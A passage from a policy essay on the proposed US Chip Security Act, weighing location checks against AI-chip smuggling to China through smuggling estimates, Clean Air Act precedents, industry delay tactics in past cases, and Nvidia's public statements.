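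Epoch's estimate for 2025 alone is a better guide to the effect of further delay. The median is 480,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, or about 40,000 a month, with a 90% range of roughly 16,000 to 107,000 a month. If smuggling continued at the median rate and a working mandate's checks would prevent a tenth of it, each month of delay would let through 4,000 H100-equivalents. If the checks would prevent half, the figure would be 20,000. Epoch says the future rate is unclear because the United States has loosened some controls and investigators have disrupted several large operations.

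Nobody knows which share is realistic. It depends on how many smuggled chips the rule covers, how many of those the check flags, and whether investigators act before the next shipment leaves. Smugglers would also adapt. Feldgoise told Tavenner that checks would produce leads and raise the cost of smuggling, but that how much smuggling this would deter was "unknowable".

Even a rough location check could help BIS prioritize its investigations. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the agency has "no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. Location checks would separate chips that are very likely still in the right place from those that deserve a closer look.

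Early warning from location checks could be especially useful if a few large operations account for most smuggling. The alleged Super Micro and Megaspeed diversions make up nearly 90% of the computing power on Epoch's list. Prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme grew over time, so an early warning might have prevented later shipments. Investigators found a gap of about 50,000 GPUs between Megaspeed's imports and the equipment Nvidia had catalogued at its sites. A location check might have revealed that gap sooner, though ordinary records eventually did. Large schemes are also more likely to attract attention, so the list may understate how much smuggling smaller ones account for.

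### When a deadline fails

A deadline changes a firm's plans only if the firm expects the government to enforce it. Nvidia has some reason to doubt that it will. Eastland reported that in 2025 the company led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove another chip bill from the annual defence package. The Chip Security Act's deadline had also grown from 180 days to a year by March 2026. Rehman assumes that industry pressure was responsible but gives no direct evidence. A company that expects another extension may prefer to spend its money on lobbying rather than on meeting the deadline.

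Nvidia's dominance also makes the deadline harder to enforce. If a small manufacturer missed it, customers could buy from a competitor, but if Nvidia missed it, the government would have to either stop a large share of American AI chip exports, including those to allies, or extend the deadline. The threat of enforcement is more believable because officials could require physical inspections while Nvidia finished its software.

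A credible deadline can push firms towards the wrong technology, because they will favour whatever they can finish in time. Most current proposals identify a chip by a secret key stored inside it. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip might extract that key. A smuggler could then send the chip to China and leave a different computer at the approved site to answer in the chip's place.

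Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of by a key stored on it. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, so a manufacturer facing a one-year deadline would probably choose keys. If the hardware protecting those keys later proved weak, fixing it might require a new chip, and the older chips would already be abroad.

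## The case for a staged mandate, and the law on what counts as proven

A staged mandate is meant to avoid a rushed design without leaving the question open for years. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment sets out such a plan in detail. The final text is still unpublished, but according to Eastland it has changed little. The amendment is therefore a reasonable guide, though negotiators may have worked from a different draft.

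### From enactment to a final rule

Huizenga's amendment gives the Commerce Secretary a series of deadlines, all counted from the day the bill becomes law:

- On the first day, the Secretary starts an assessment of possible methods and their costs.
- Within 210 days, the Secretary reports to Congress on which methods the department plans to propose and how it would introduce them.
- Within 270 days, the Secretary publishes proposed regulations and invites public comment.
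- Within one year, the Secretary issues a final rule and requires the checks on exported chips.
- Within two years, and annually for three years after that, the Secretary assesses whether the checks need strengthening.

The schedule is tight. Officials would have about 60 days to turn the report into proposed regulations, then 95 days to collect comments, answer them and finish the rule. Any field trial meant to inform the report would have to fit into the first seven months, though the amendment does not require one. The Secretary must recommend methods that are technically feasible and would detect smuggling effectively, but could base that judgement on existing studies and expert advice.

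The first rule could use only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. A method finished eight months later, while officials were still writing the rule, would have to wait for the later round of improvements. The amendment is therefore not technology-forcing, at least in its first year.

The amendment accepts audits, company declarations, ping-based verification, or anything else that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip. An American company that relies on declarations must keep secure control of its chips through operation, repair and disposal. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, a distributor in a smuggling hub might have to use ping-based verification, while an American cloud company in Germany could file declarations instead.

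Inspectors can already count chips in a building, so at least one method is feasible today. The Secretary could issue a rule even if ping-based verification failed every trial. The industry's phrase "potentially infeasible" is therefore hard to apply to the amendment as a whole, although it may still apply to particular methods.

The amendment also includes a waiver with demanding conditions. The Secretary would have to find that the checks placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that existing export-control powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rule. Congress would receive 30 days' notice, with a detailed quantitative analysis.

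None of those conditions covers a check that works badly. If ping-based verification produced too many false alarms, the Secretary would have to use other parts of the amendment to leave the method out of the recommendations or change the rule later.

### Which changes answered the industry's letter

The original bill's 180-day deadline came before any assessment, according to AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the House version. The later assessment dealt with additional features, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, so Nvidia's fear of kill switches had some basis in the text.

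The U.S. House draft of 15 July 2025, which predates the trade associations' letter, already contained many of the concessions in the 2026 amendment.

| Provision | Bill of May 2025 | Draft of 15 July 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Study before the first requirement | None | None | Report to Congress within 210 days |
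| Public comment on a proposed rule | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Proposed rule within 270 days |
| Purpose of the check | Verify location | Verify location | Verify that nobody has illegally diverted the chip |
| Accepted methods | Unspecified | Audits, company declarations, pings and others | Audits, company declarations, pings and others |
| Kill switches | Secretary to study ways of modifying smuggled chips | No instruction to require them | No instruction to require them |
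| Hardware changes | Permitted | No instruction to require hardware-based location checks | No instruction to require physical changes for location checks |
| Waiver | None | Only after a new rule on foreign-made chips | On competitiveness and security grounds |
| Formal study of tampering | Within one year, after the first requirement | Within two years, after the first requirement | Within two years, after the first requirement |

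The associations may have raised the same points privately before July, but the letter cannot have caused changes that legislators had already drafted. The later changes are more plausible responses to it. The study and the proposed rule partly meet the request for a review first. Dropping location as the required purpose helps data centres that a ping cannot reach.

ITI (2025) asked Congress to support the study of location verification proposed in the White House's AI Action Plan instead of advancing the bill as it then stood. But the June amendment provides for both a study and a mandate.

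Legislators weakened the mandate further between March and June 2026. The committee's version, which Rehman quotes, required checks "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment limits them to what is consistent with the Secretary's recommendations. In March, the bill required the final rule to make companies report any chip whose status the check could not confirm, but the June amendment made that duty optional.

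The timing of the tampering study has improved least. All three texts require the Secretary to formally examine how easily smugglers could defeat the checks, but not until after the first requirement is due. The Secretary could order adversarial testing during the first 210 days but would not have to.

### The "adequately demonstrated" test

American courts have spent half a century deciding how much proof a regulator needs before relying on a new technology, and many of the leading cases concern air pollution. Under section 111 of the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets emission limits for new industrial plants. It bases each limit on what a plant could achieve with the best system of reducing emissions that has been "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. Plants must meet the limit, but they generally don't have to use that system.

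Congress did not define "adequately demonstrated", so the job fell to the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears challenges to national air standards. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), cement makers challenged a limit on dust from new plants. The court held that a technology had to be available for the new plants that would need it, but did not have to be in routine use already. The EPA could project from existing technology, as long as its projections were reasonable and not "crystal ball" guesswork.

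The court still sent the rule back, because the EPA had not disclosed the details of its tests in time for the cement makers to respond and had not properly answered their criticisms. The agency could rely on limited evidence, but it had to let opponents examine it.

*Essex Chemical Corp. v. Ruckelshaus*, decided later that year, concerned sulphuric acid plants and coal-fired boilers. The court described an adequately demonstrated system as reasonably reliable, reasonably efficient and not exorbitantly costly, economically or environmentally. An emission limit could be stricter than what the industry routinely achieved, but it could not be purely theoretical or experimental. The same court was more sceptical of the EPA's predictions about car engines in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, also decided in 1973.

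Whether the tested plants resemble the ones that will have to comply matters more than how many were tested, and these decisions set no minimum number. In *National Lime Association v. EPA* (1980), the court rejected limits for lime kilns because the agency had not shown that its few test results represented the industry as a whole. Differences in raw materials, fuel and equipment might have made the limits much harder for other plants to meet.

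Under this test, the trade associations' demand for validation "at a global deployment scale" would be far too strict. TechNet, one of the seven signatories, also objects that the location checks "remain largely untested at scale", but a lack of large-scale testing would not by itself invalidate a standard under *Portland Cement* or *Essex*. A regulator could project from smaller trials if it explained why the results should hold elsewhere.

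### Sulphur scrubbers

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from a power station's exhaust, usually by spraying the gas with a mixture of water and lime or limestone. In 1971 the EPA limited new coal-fired plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat from their fuel. Plants could comply by burning low-sulphur coal or installing scrubbers.

Few American power stations had scrubbers at the time, and the early ones were unreliable because mineral deposits blocked the pipes and acidic liquid corroded the equipment. Utilities argued that the technology was unproven, and American Electric Power made the case in a national newspaper campaign in 1974. After public hearings in 1973, the EPA had concluded that engineers could solve the remaining problems. The utilities were right that early scrubbers broke down, but this did not show whether later ones would have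 the same faults.

In 1977 Congress strengthened the requirement by making new coal plants remove a percentage of their sulphur dioxide, so a utility could no longer comply just by buying cleaner coal. The EPA's 1979 rule required plants to remove 70% to 90%, depending on their emissions. Utilities argued that no one had shown existing scrubbers could sustain 90% removal on high-sulphur coal.

The appeals court upheld the rule in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981). The EPA had combined results from test facilities and working plants with an engineering analysis of how better design and operation would raise performance. The court allowed the agency to assume these improvements if substantial evidence showed that they were feasible and would produce the required results. So an agency could set a limit that existing equipment did not reliably meet, but it had to explain how new equipment would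 meet it.

Scrubbers became cheaper and removed more sulphur as utilities installed and operated them. Margaret Taylor, Edward Rubin and David Hounshell examined the technology's patents, costs and operating record in *Effect of Government Actions on Technological Innovation for SO2 Control* (2003). They found that regulation, including anticipated regulation, stimulated invention more than government research funding alone.

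This supports the case for acting before full-scale proof, but it does not show that Congress chose the best policy, because a technology can work well enough to require and still cost more than another way to get the same result. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that the percentage requirement was an expensive way to reduce pollution. It also protected eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, because utilities would need scrubbers even if they bought cleaner coal from the West.

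The comparison with chips is also limited because early scrubbers failed for chemical and mechanical reasons, which engineers could study and correct, whereas smugglers would look for weaknesses in a location check and change their methods when it improved. A regulator could reasonably predict from a small trial how the check would perform for honest customers, but would need separate evidence about determined smugglers. Most pilots involve willing operators, so their results, like those of the lime-kiln tests, may not represent the cases that matter most.

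### Carbon capture

The same words have led to a longer and less conclusive dispute over carbon capture. In the usual method, a chemical solvent absorbs carbon dioxide from a power station's exhaust. Heating the solvent releases the gas, which operators can compress and store underground.

The EPA's 2015 rule allowed new coal plants to emit up to 1,400 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity. The agency calculated that an efficient plant could meet this limit by capturing about a fifth of its carbon dioxide. The EPA's main full-scale example was a unit of about 110 megawatts at the Boundary Dam power station in Saskatchewan, Canada, which had begun capturing carbon in October 2014. The agency also cited smaller projects and experience in other industries.

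Under the Energy Policy Act of 2005, the EPA may not treat a technology as adequately demonstrated solely because a project that received assistance under that law has used it. This limit is sensible because a subsidised project can show that equipment works without showing that an ordinary company could afford it. The agency's 2014 proposal relied partly on planned American projects with federal support, and critics said this broke the law. The agency replied that the word "solely" still allowed it to consider those projects alongside other evidence. The final rule gave more weight to Boundary Dam, which had Canadian government money but no American subsidy.

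Boundary Dam had serious operating problems in its first year. The EPA could answer that its rule required much less capture than the plant's design target of about 90%, and opponents could reply that one troubled unit, open for a year, was a weak basis for a national rule. The appeals court put the case on hold in 2017 after a change of administration and never ruled on the dispute. The rule also produced little new evidence, because American utilities had almost stopped planning coal plants.

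In 2024 the EPA went much further, setting limits based on 90% capture from 2032 for coal plants that intended to operate beyond 2038 and for new gas plants that ran for much of the year. Besides Boundary Dam, the agency could now cite Petra Nova, a project near Houston that treated the exhaust from about 240 megawatts of a coal plant's output. Petra Nova opened in 2017, stopped in 2020 when low oil prices hurt its sales of carbon dioxide to an oil field, and restarted in 2023. Because the project had received a federal grant, the EPA used it alongside other evidence.

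States and power companies argued that these projects did not show that a whole power station could sustain 90% capture. They also said the country did not have enough pipelines and storage sites. The EPA pointed to suppliers' performance guarantees and to the years available before 2032. The appeals court refused to suspend the rule in July 2024, and the Supreme Court did the same in October. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the challengers were likely to win on at least some of their claims, but would not suffer serious harm before the appeals court could decide the case.

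In June 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, proposed to repeal its carbon limits for power plants. The courts had still not decided whether 90% capture was "adequately demonstrated". As an alternative to full repeal, the EPA proposed to find that it was not. The agency was considering the same few projects as a year earlier, when it had reached the opposite conclusion. The standard leaves so much to judgement that a change of government can affect the EPA's finding more than a new result does.

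Judges may also examine such findings more closely. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. Courts will have to decide for themselves what "adequately demonstrated" means, though they may still give weight to an agency's technical findings.

### Who would check the evidence for a chip rule

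The June amendment is more cautious than the Clean Air Act about which technology a rule can rely on. The EPA can rely on technology it reasonably expects to be available when new plants need it, but the first chip rule could use only techniques that were feasible on the day the law took effect. A sulphur scrubber mandate on those terms might have tied the industry to the unreliable designs of the early 1970s, at least until regulators revised the rule.

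The amendment is much weaker on outside review. It would apply an existing export-control provision to the new rule. That provision, as published on the federal government's govinfo site, exempts export-control decisions from the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. A chipmaker could not use that general law to argue that the Commerce Department had ignored contrary evidence. Car insurers used the law successfully in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) to challenge a regulator's decision to drop a car-safety requirement.

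The exemption would also make it harder for supporters of the mandate to enforce the one-year deadline, because they could not use the general law that lets people ask a court to order an agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed. The amendment requires public consultation, and Congress could question the Secretary's report. But nobody outside the government could make officials disclose their test data and answer criticism of it, as the cement makers could in 1973.

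### When a regulator can report that a technology is not ready

Congress has tried another kind of staged mandate for cars. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 directed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require new passenger cars to have technology that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. The final rule was due by November 2024, and manufacturers would then have two to three years to comply. If NHTSA could not write a rule that met the usual legal tests for safety standards, including practicability, it could take up to three more years, reporting to Congress annually on the reasons. The law also requires a further report if there is no rule after ten years. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 but missed the November deadline. It had good reason to be careful, since even a very low error rate would stop many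 sober people from using their cars. But the law set no penalty for missing the deadline and did not specify what evidence would be enough.

### Delay and formality

Supporters of a quick chip mandate fear the same outcome. Rehman calculates that stronger checks might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment, because the Secretary has two years to assess them and up to two more to impose them. Even then, the Secretary could decline to impose them. Rehman points out that the deadlines are upper limits and wants the public to press the Commerce Department to move faster.

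Moving the first deadline from 180 days to one year adds about six months. If smuggling continued at Epoch AI's median rate for 2025, and the checks would have stopped a tenth of it, the delay would let about 24,000 more H100-equivalents into China. That may be acceptable to avoid a badly designed rule, but only if officials use the six months to find faults.

Industry can make the opposite complaint, that the study would be a formality. The Secretary "shall require" the checks within a year, regardless of the assessment's findings, and the report must include the methods the department plans to propose. The study could change the method, the cost or the countries affected, but could hardly result in a finding that no mandate was justified.

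Both complaints are reasonable, and both arise partly because the amendment sets no measurable standard for the study, such as a maximum rate of false alarms or a minimum success rate against people trying to fake a chip's location. This is the amendment's main weakness. Without a standard, a Secretary who favours the mandate could approve almost any method, while one who opposes it could keep finding reasons to wait. Congress could leave the figures to technical experts but require the department to publish them before testing begins.

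Congress could also decide in advance what happens if the Secretary misses the deadline. Under the June amendment, companies could then keep exporting chips without the new checks, so delay would favour opponents of the mandate. By contrast, a 1984 law banned companies from burying untreated hazardous waste if the EPA had not set treatment standards by fixed dates, so companies that wanted to keep using landfills had a reason to want the standards finished on time. A similar provision for chips could require on-site audits after one year if the Secretary had not issued a rule. Audits take a lot of labour, so manufacturers would have a reason to help finish a cheaper alternative.

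## Requests for further study in other industries

The trade associations present their request for more study as ordinary caution, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls it "a delay tactic". Makers of leaded petrol, cigarettes and chlorofluorocarbons also asked for more evidence before governments acted. Historians have since read many of these firms' internal papers and can compare what the firms said with what they knew.

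### Proof of harm, of the remedy and of the cost

A firm that asks for more evidence may want proof that there is any harm, that the proposed remedy works, or that the cost is bearable. The associations asked for all three in their July 2025 letter, urging Congress to understand the scope of the problem, assess whether location checks would be effective, and weigh the risks and unintended consequences.

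Investigators can look for smuggled chips without any new law, and engineers can test a location check on a sample of chips. The cost of complying is harder for outsiders to judge in advance, because the firms hold most of the figures. After firms have complied, researchers can compare the forecast costs with the actual costs, as several studies have done.

A firm can also be wrong about one question and right about another. For example, smuggling could be widespread, and location checks could still fail to reduce it. When a firm treats the three questions as one, answering one never seems to settle the matter, because the other two are still open.

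### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped petrol engines from knocking, a fault in which some of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924, five workers died and dozens fell ill at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive. The US Surgeon General called a conference on the additive for May 1925, and the manufacturer suspended sales.

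Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised the industry, told the conference that nobody should abandon such a useful product on the basis of opinions. He said the company would stop selling it if critics could show an actual danger to the public. The environmental scientist Jerome Nriagu later called this demand that critics prove harm the "Kehoe paradigm".

A government committee then studied 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, for about seven months. It reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. But it warned that longer exposure might reveal harm that a short study could not, and it recommended that the government continue the research. The government did not continue it, and for the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research, much of it in Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati.

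The firms knew from the start that the additive itself was poisonous. Pierre du Pont, chairman of the chemical company DuPont, wrote in 1922 that it caused lead poisoning almost immediately if absorbed through the skin. Thomas Midgley, who led research at General Motors, took time off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. The following year he washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters to show that it was safe. There is much less evidence that the firms knew in the 1920s that exhaust fumes would harm the public.

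Scientists from outside the industry eventually supplied the proof. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural, at levels Kehoe had treated as normal. In 1973, 48 years after the conference, the EPA ordered refiners to start reducing the lead in petrol. Carmakers also needed unleaded fuel by then, because lead ruins catalytic converters. Americans' average blood lead level fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

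A manufacturer of the additive challenged the 1973 rule in court and lost. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the agency could act on a significant risk without first proving that lead from petrol had injured anyone. The agency therefore no longer had to meet Kehoe's demand before regulating.

### Tobacco

By 1953, studies of patients had linked smoking to lung cancer, and researchers had produced tumours by painting cigarette tar on mice. That December the heads of the leading American tobacco companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It said there was "no proof" that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer and announced a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee to study the question.

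The tobacco companies, like Kehoe, asked for proof of harm, but they offered to pay for the research themselves. The committee and its successor funded real scientists for more than forty years, though much of their work had little to do with whether cigarettes caused cancer. The companies cited the continuing research as a sign that the question was still open.

Some people in the tobacco industry already thought the evidence linked smoking to lung cancer. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for the company and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Three British industry scientists who toured American companies and laboratories in 1958 reported that, with one exception, everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. An executive at Brown & Williamson, another tobacco company, wrote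 "doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

The Surgeon General concluded in January 1964, ten years after the Frank Statement, that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Warnings appeared on cigarette packets in 1966, but Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco until 2009. The industry's request for more research does not explain all of that delay, since smoking was popular and tobacco states were powerful in Congress. Lawsuits did the most to discredit the request. In the 1990s, leaks and court orders made millions of pages of company records public, and a 1998 settlement with the states closed the research committee's successor. In 2006, a federal judge ruled that the companies had fraudulently denied the dangers of smoking for decades.

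### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were drifting into the upper atmosphere and releasing chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, asked for measurements to confirm the theory before any ban. It publicly promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that its products endangered health by depleting the ozone layer.

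The scientific uncertainty about CFCs was more genuine than in the tobacco case. The National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. It lowered the estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and to 2–4% in 1984. A company that had asked to wait for better science could reasonably say that the newer estimates supported its position.

DuPont's private knowledge was mainly about the remedy. Its researchers had identified possible substitutes between 1975 and 1980, but the company cut back the work because the substitutes would cost more and no regulation required customers to buy them. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if governments created a market. The remaining question was cost, and the answer depended partly on what governments did.

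The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, four years after the theory that CFCs destroy ozone appeared, but other uses kept growing. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, still told three senators on 4 March 1988 that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

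DuPont took 14 years to reach that decision, but it did respond to the kind of evidence it had asked for. It also expected to sell the substitutes, and *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that this commercial interest helps to explain the change. The timing fits both explanations.

### The scholarship on delay

*Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), by David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later ran the US workplace safety agency, takes its title from the Brown & Williamson memo. Michaels describes consultants who reanalyse unwelcome studies for companies and find enough uncertainty to hold up a rule. He argues that a regulator who waits for certainty will never act, because no study is perfect. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, traces a small group of prominent physicists who disputed the evidence on a series of subjects, including tobacco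 smoke, ozone and climate change.

*The Science for Profit Model* (2021), by Tess Legg, Jenny Hatchard and Anna Gilmore, brings such findings together from research on eight industries. It identifies ways companies influence how scientists conduct research, how others interpret it and how governments use it. One way is to change what counts as proof, as Kehoe did when he treated a lack of evidence about long-term exposure as a reason to continue sales. Firms can also cooperate to delay a remedy, as the Justice Department alleged in its 1969 antitrust suit against the carmakers over pollution controls.

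Research on AI companies is newer and has fewer internal documents to draw on. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing which issues reach the political agenda, and nine described companies managing the information that officials receive. The study records what experts believe is happening, but it does not show how often the companies' technical arguments are wrong.

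The main objection to the older scholarship is that it mostly covers cases in which the product turned out to be harmful, so it cannot show how often a request for more study is justified. Companies that turn out to be right are also less likely to be sued, so their internal papers are more likely to stay private.

Saccharin manufacturers had an obvious financial motive to ask for more evidence, but in their case the request was justified. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Manufacturers campaigned against the ban, and Congress suspended it to allow further research and required a warning label. Scientists later found that the tumours arose through a process that does not occur in humans, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

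### What Nvidia said about feasibility

The tobacco papers were damaging because they showed companies denying in public what their own scientists had told them in private. The closest equivalent in the chip dispute is Representative Foster's unconfirmed account that Nvidia privately told him it could implement safeguards that its trade association called "potentially infeasible". According to Infobae, Foster did not ask why Nvidia had not adopted tracking voluntarily if it was possible.

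Former congressional staffers describe the private conversations differently. In Semafor reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), they say Nvidia told them in 2025 that it could not build a way to locate its chips. The company said this would take entirely new technology and that the tracking would still be easy to fake. One former staffer said the committee spent six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices.

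If the staffers are right, Nvidia said much the same in private in 2025 as it did in public. Both accounts could be accurate, since Foster may have spoken to engineers while the staffers spoke to lobbyists. The bill also became easier to comply with when legislators added audits and company declarations. Without dates and names, the two accounts don't show what the company believed.

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could show which country a chip was in, and it had already demonstrated the software privately, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. The software used security features that the chips already had, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking would take entirely new technology. Independent experts had told Reuters in 2025 that much of what was needed was already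 in Nvidia's chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association issued its "potentially infeasible" statement about three months after Nvidia's announcement. It could reasonably have replied that a tool for willing customers had not been tested against smugglers, but it did not do so in the part of the statement that trade publications reproduced.

It is also unclear how far the association was speaking for Nvidia. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, has sat on its board since 2018. In CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, an unnamed former official of the association says that Teter came to dominate the association and that Nvidia would overrule even conciliatory phrases acknowledging national security concerns. Nvidia replied that Teter "engages in respectful back-and-forth", and the association did not comment. If the former official is right,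 the association's statements are better evidence of what Nvidia wanted to say than of what chipmakers as a group believed.

### What Huang said about diversion

Nvidia has also disputed the harm, and its public statements on this have changed more clearly. Huang made his "no evidence" remark in May 2025, the month legislators introduced the bill, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. He called diversion implausible because the chips are built into servers as tall as a wardrobe and as heavy as an elephant, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. In November 2025 he told Bloomberg the company had found "no diversion".

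On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang publicly repeated a concession he had made behind closed doors, telling the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it" (Business Today, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*). The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he attributed the smuggling to buyers several sales removed from Nvidia and said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed.

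Senator Warren asked Jensen Huang whether chips had been reaching China when he gave the Bloomberg interview. Huang answered that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* notes that he did not answer yes or no when asked whether his earlier statements about Megaspeed were true. He said only, "I made statements that were truthful."

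Some of what Nvidia knew in 2025 makes the denial look careless at best. Huang testified that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to inspect its shipments, and that Teter then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. The listing came in June 2025, five months before the Bloomberg interview. Huang said he learned of it later but could not recall when. He knew by some point in 2024 that governments were investigating Megaspeed.

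None of this proves that Huang knew chips were reaching China and lied about it. A company that has not looked very hard can truthfully say it has "no evidence." The Business Times reports that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on its global trade compliance team. Congress should have given little weight to a denial based on so little checking, even if Huang believed it.

Nvidia now plays down the scale of smuggling instead of denying it. Investigators can test that claim with better estimates, but those estimates would not show whether location checks work. Huang's record is therefore a good reason to distrust the company's assurances about diversion, but a weaker reason to dismiss its engineering objections.

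### The GAIN AI Act and the word "impossible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association had made an even stronger claim about another bill, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over buyers in China and other restricted countries. Neuffer (2025), the association's president, wrote to congressional leaders on 5 September that the bill's requirements would be "impossible to comply with as a practical matter".

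Neuffer's reasons concerned the wording of the bill. To get an export licence, a company would have had to certify that no one in the United States wanted the chips. He read this to mean that any American buyer could hold up a sale indefinitely just by expressing interest. Because manufacturers make many chips to order, the normal production time might also count as a backlog of unmet American demand.

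A trial could not have settled these objections, because they depend on what the bill required a company to promise. If Neuffer read the bill correctly, Congress could have fixed the problem by limiting who could block a sale and for how long. He instead asked Congress to drop the bill from the defence package.

Congress rejected the chip export bill in December 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported, so nobody found out whether companies could have complied. At the December 2026 hearing, Huang said that American companies should get the most advanced chips first. Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, reminded him that Nvidia had lobbied against that. Huang said he did not know the details of the bill, according to Eastland. His answer casts doubt on how strongly Nvidia objected to the bill's aim, but Neuffer's complaint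 about the certification could still be correct.

### Motive, and the documents that would show it

A bad motive does not make an argument wrong. Anyone can check whether some data centres have no internet connection, whoever raises the point. Motive matters more when Congress has to take a company's word on something like an unpublished cost estimate or internal test results.

A chipmaker's request for more study is weak evidence about the technology, because the company might make it whether or not it believes the technology works. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a company would ask for a study if it believed location checks would fail, and an 80% chance if it believed they would work but reduce its sales (both figures are invented). If the two beliefs seemed equally likely beforehand, the request raises the chance that the company expects failure from 50% to only about 53%. An admission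 against the company's interests is stronger evidence for Congress, which is why Nvidia's December 2025 announcement is useful.

Several kinds of document would help settle the question of motive:

- Nvidia's internal engineering assessments of location checks from before March 2026, including any attempts to fake a chip's location;
- notes from the technical discussions that Foster describes;
- drafts of the July 2025 letter and the March 2026 statement, with the comments of the companies that reviewed them;
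- lobbying plans that explain why the company or the association wanted a review.

The case would resemble tobacco if the engineers had reported that the checks worked while the lobbyists were telling Congress that the checks could not be built. If the engineers had instead reported frequent false alarms or easy ways to cheat, the request for testing would look sincere. The papers might also show that the engineers had real doubts and that those doubts were convenient for the executives.

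At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all documents related to the matters under investigation (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But preserving documents doesn't make them public, and in the tobacco case that took lawsuits, about forty years after the Frank Statement.

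## How a demand for deployment evidence can become self-defeating

A demand for more evidence can block a law even when the demand is sincere. Suppose a legislature will not require a feature until it has seen the feature work at scale, and manufacturers will not install the feature at scale until the law requires it. Each can then wait for the other indefinitely without acting unreasonably.

A demand for deployment evidence is self-defeating only if nobody has a reason to deploy the feature other than the proposed mandate. If customers will pay for it, or a foreign government requires it, the evidence will arrive without the mandate. People can check whether such a reason exists in a particular market.

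It can also be partly true. Data-centre operators who want to keep track of their own chips may install a location check voluntarily, but smugglers won't.

Whether a demand for evidence is self-defeating depends largely on the kind of evidence a legislature asks for. The trade associations' request for tests against attackers is not self-defeating, but their demand for validation "at a global deployment scale" might be.

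### What waiting is worth

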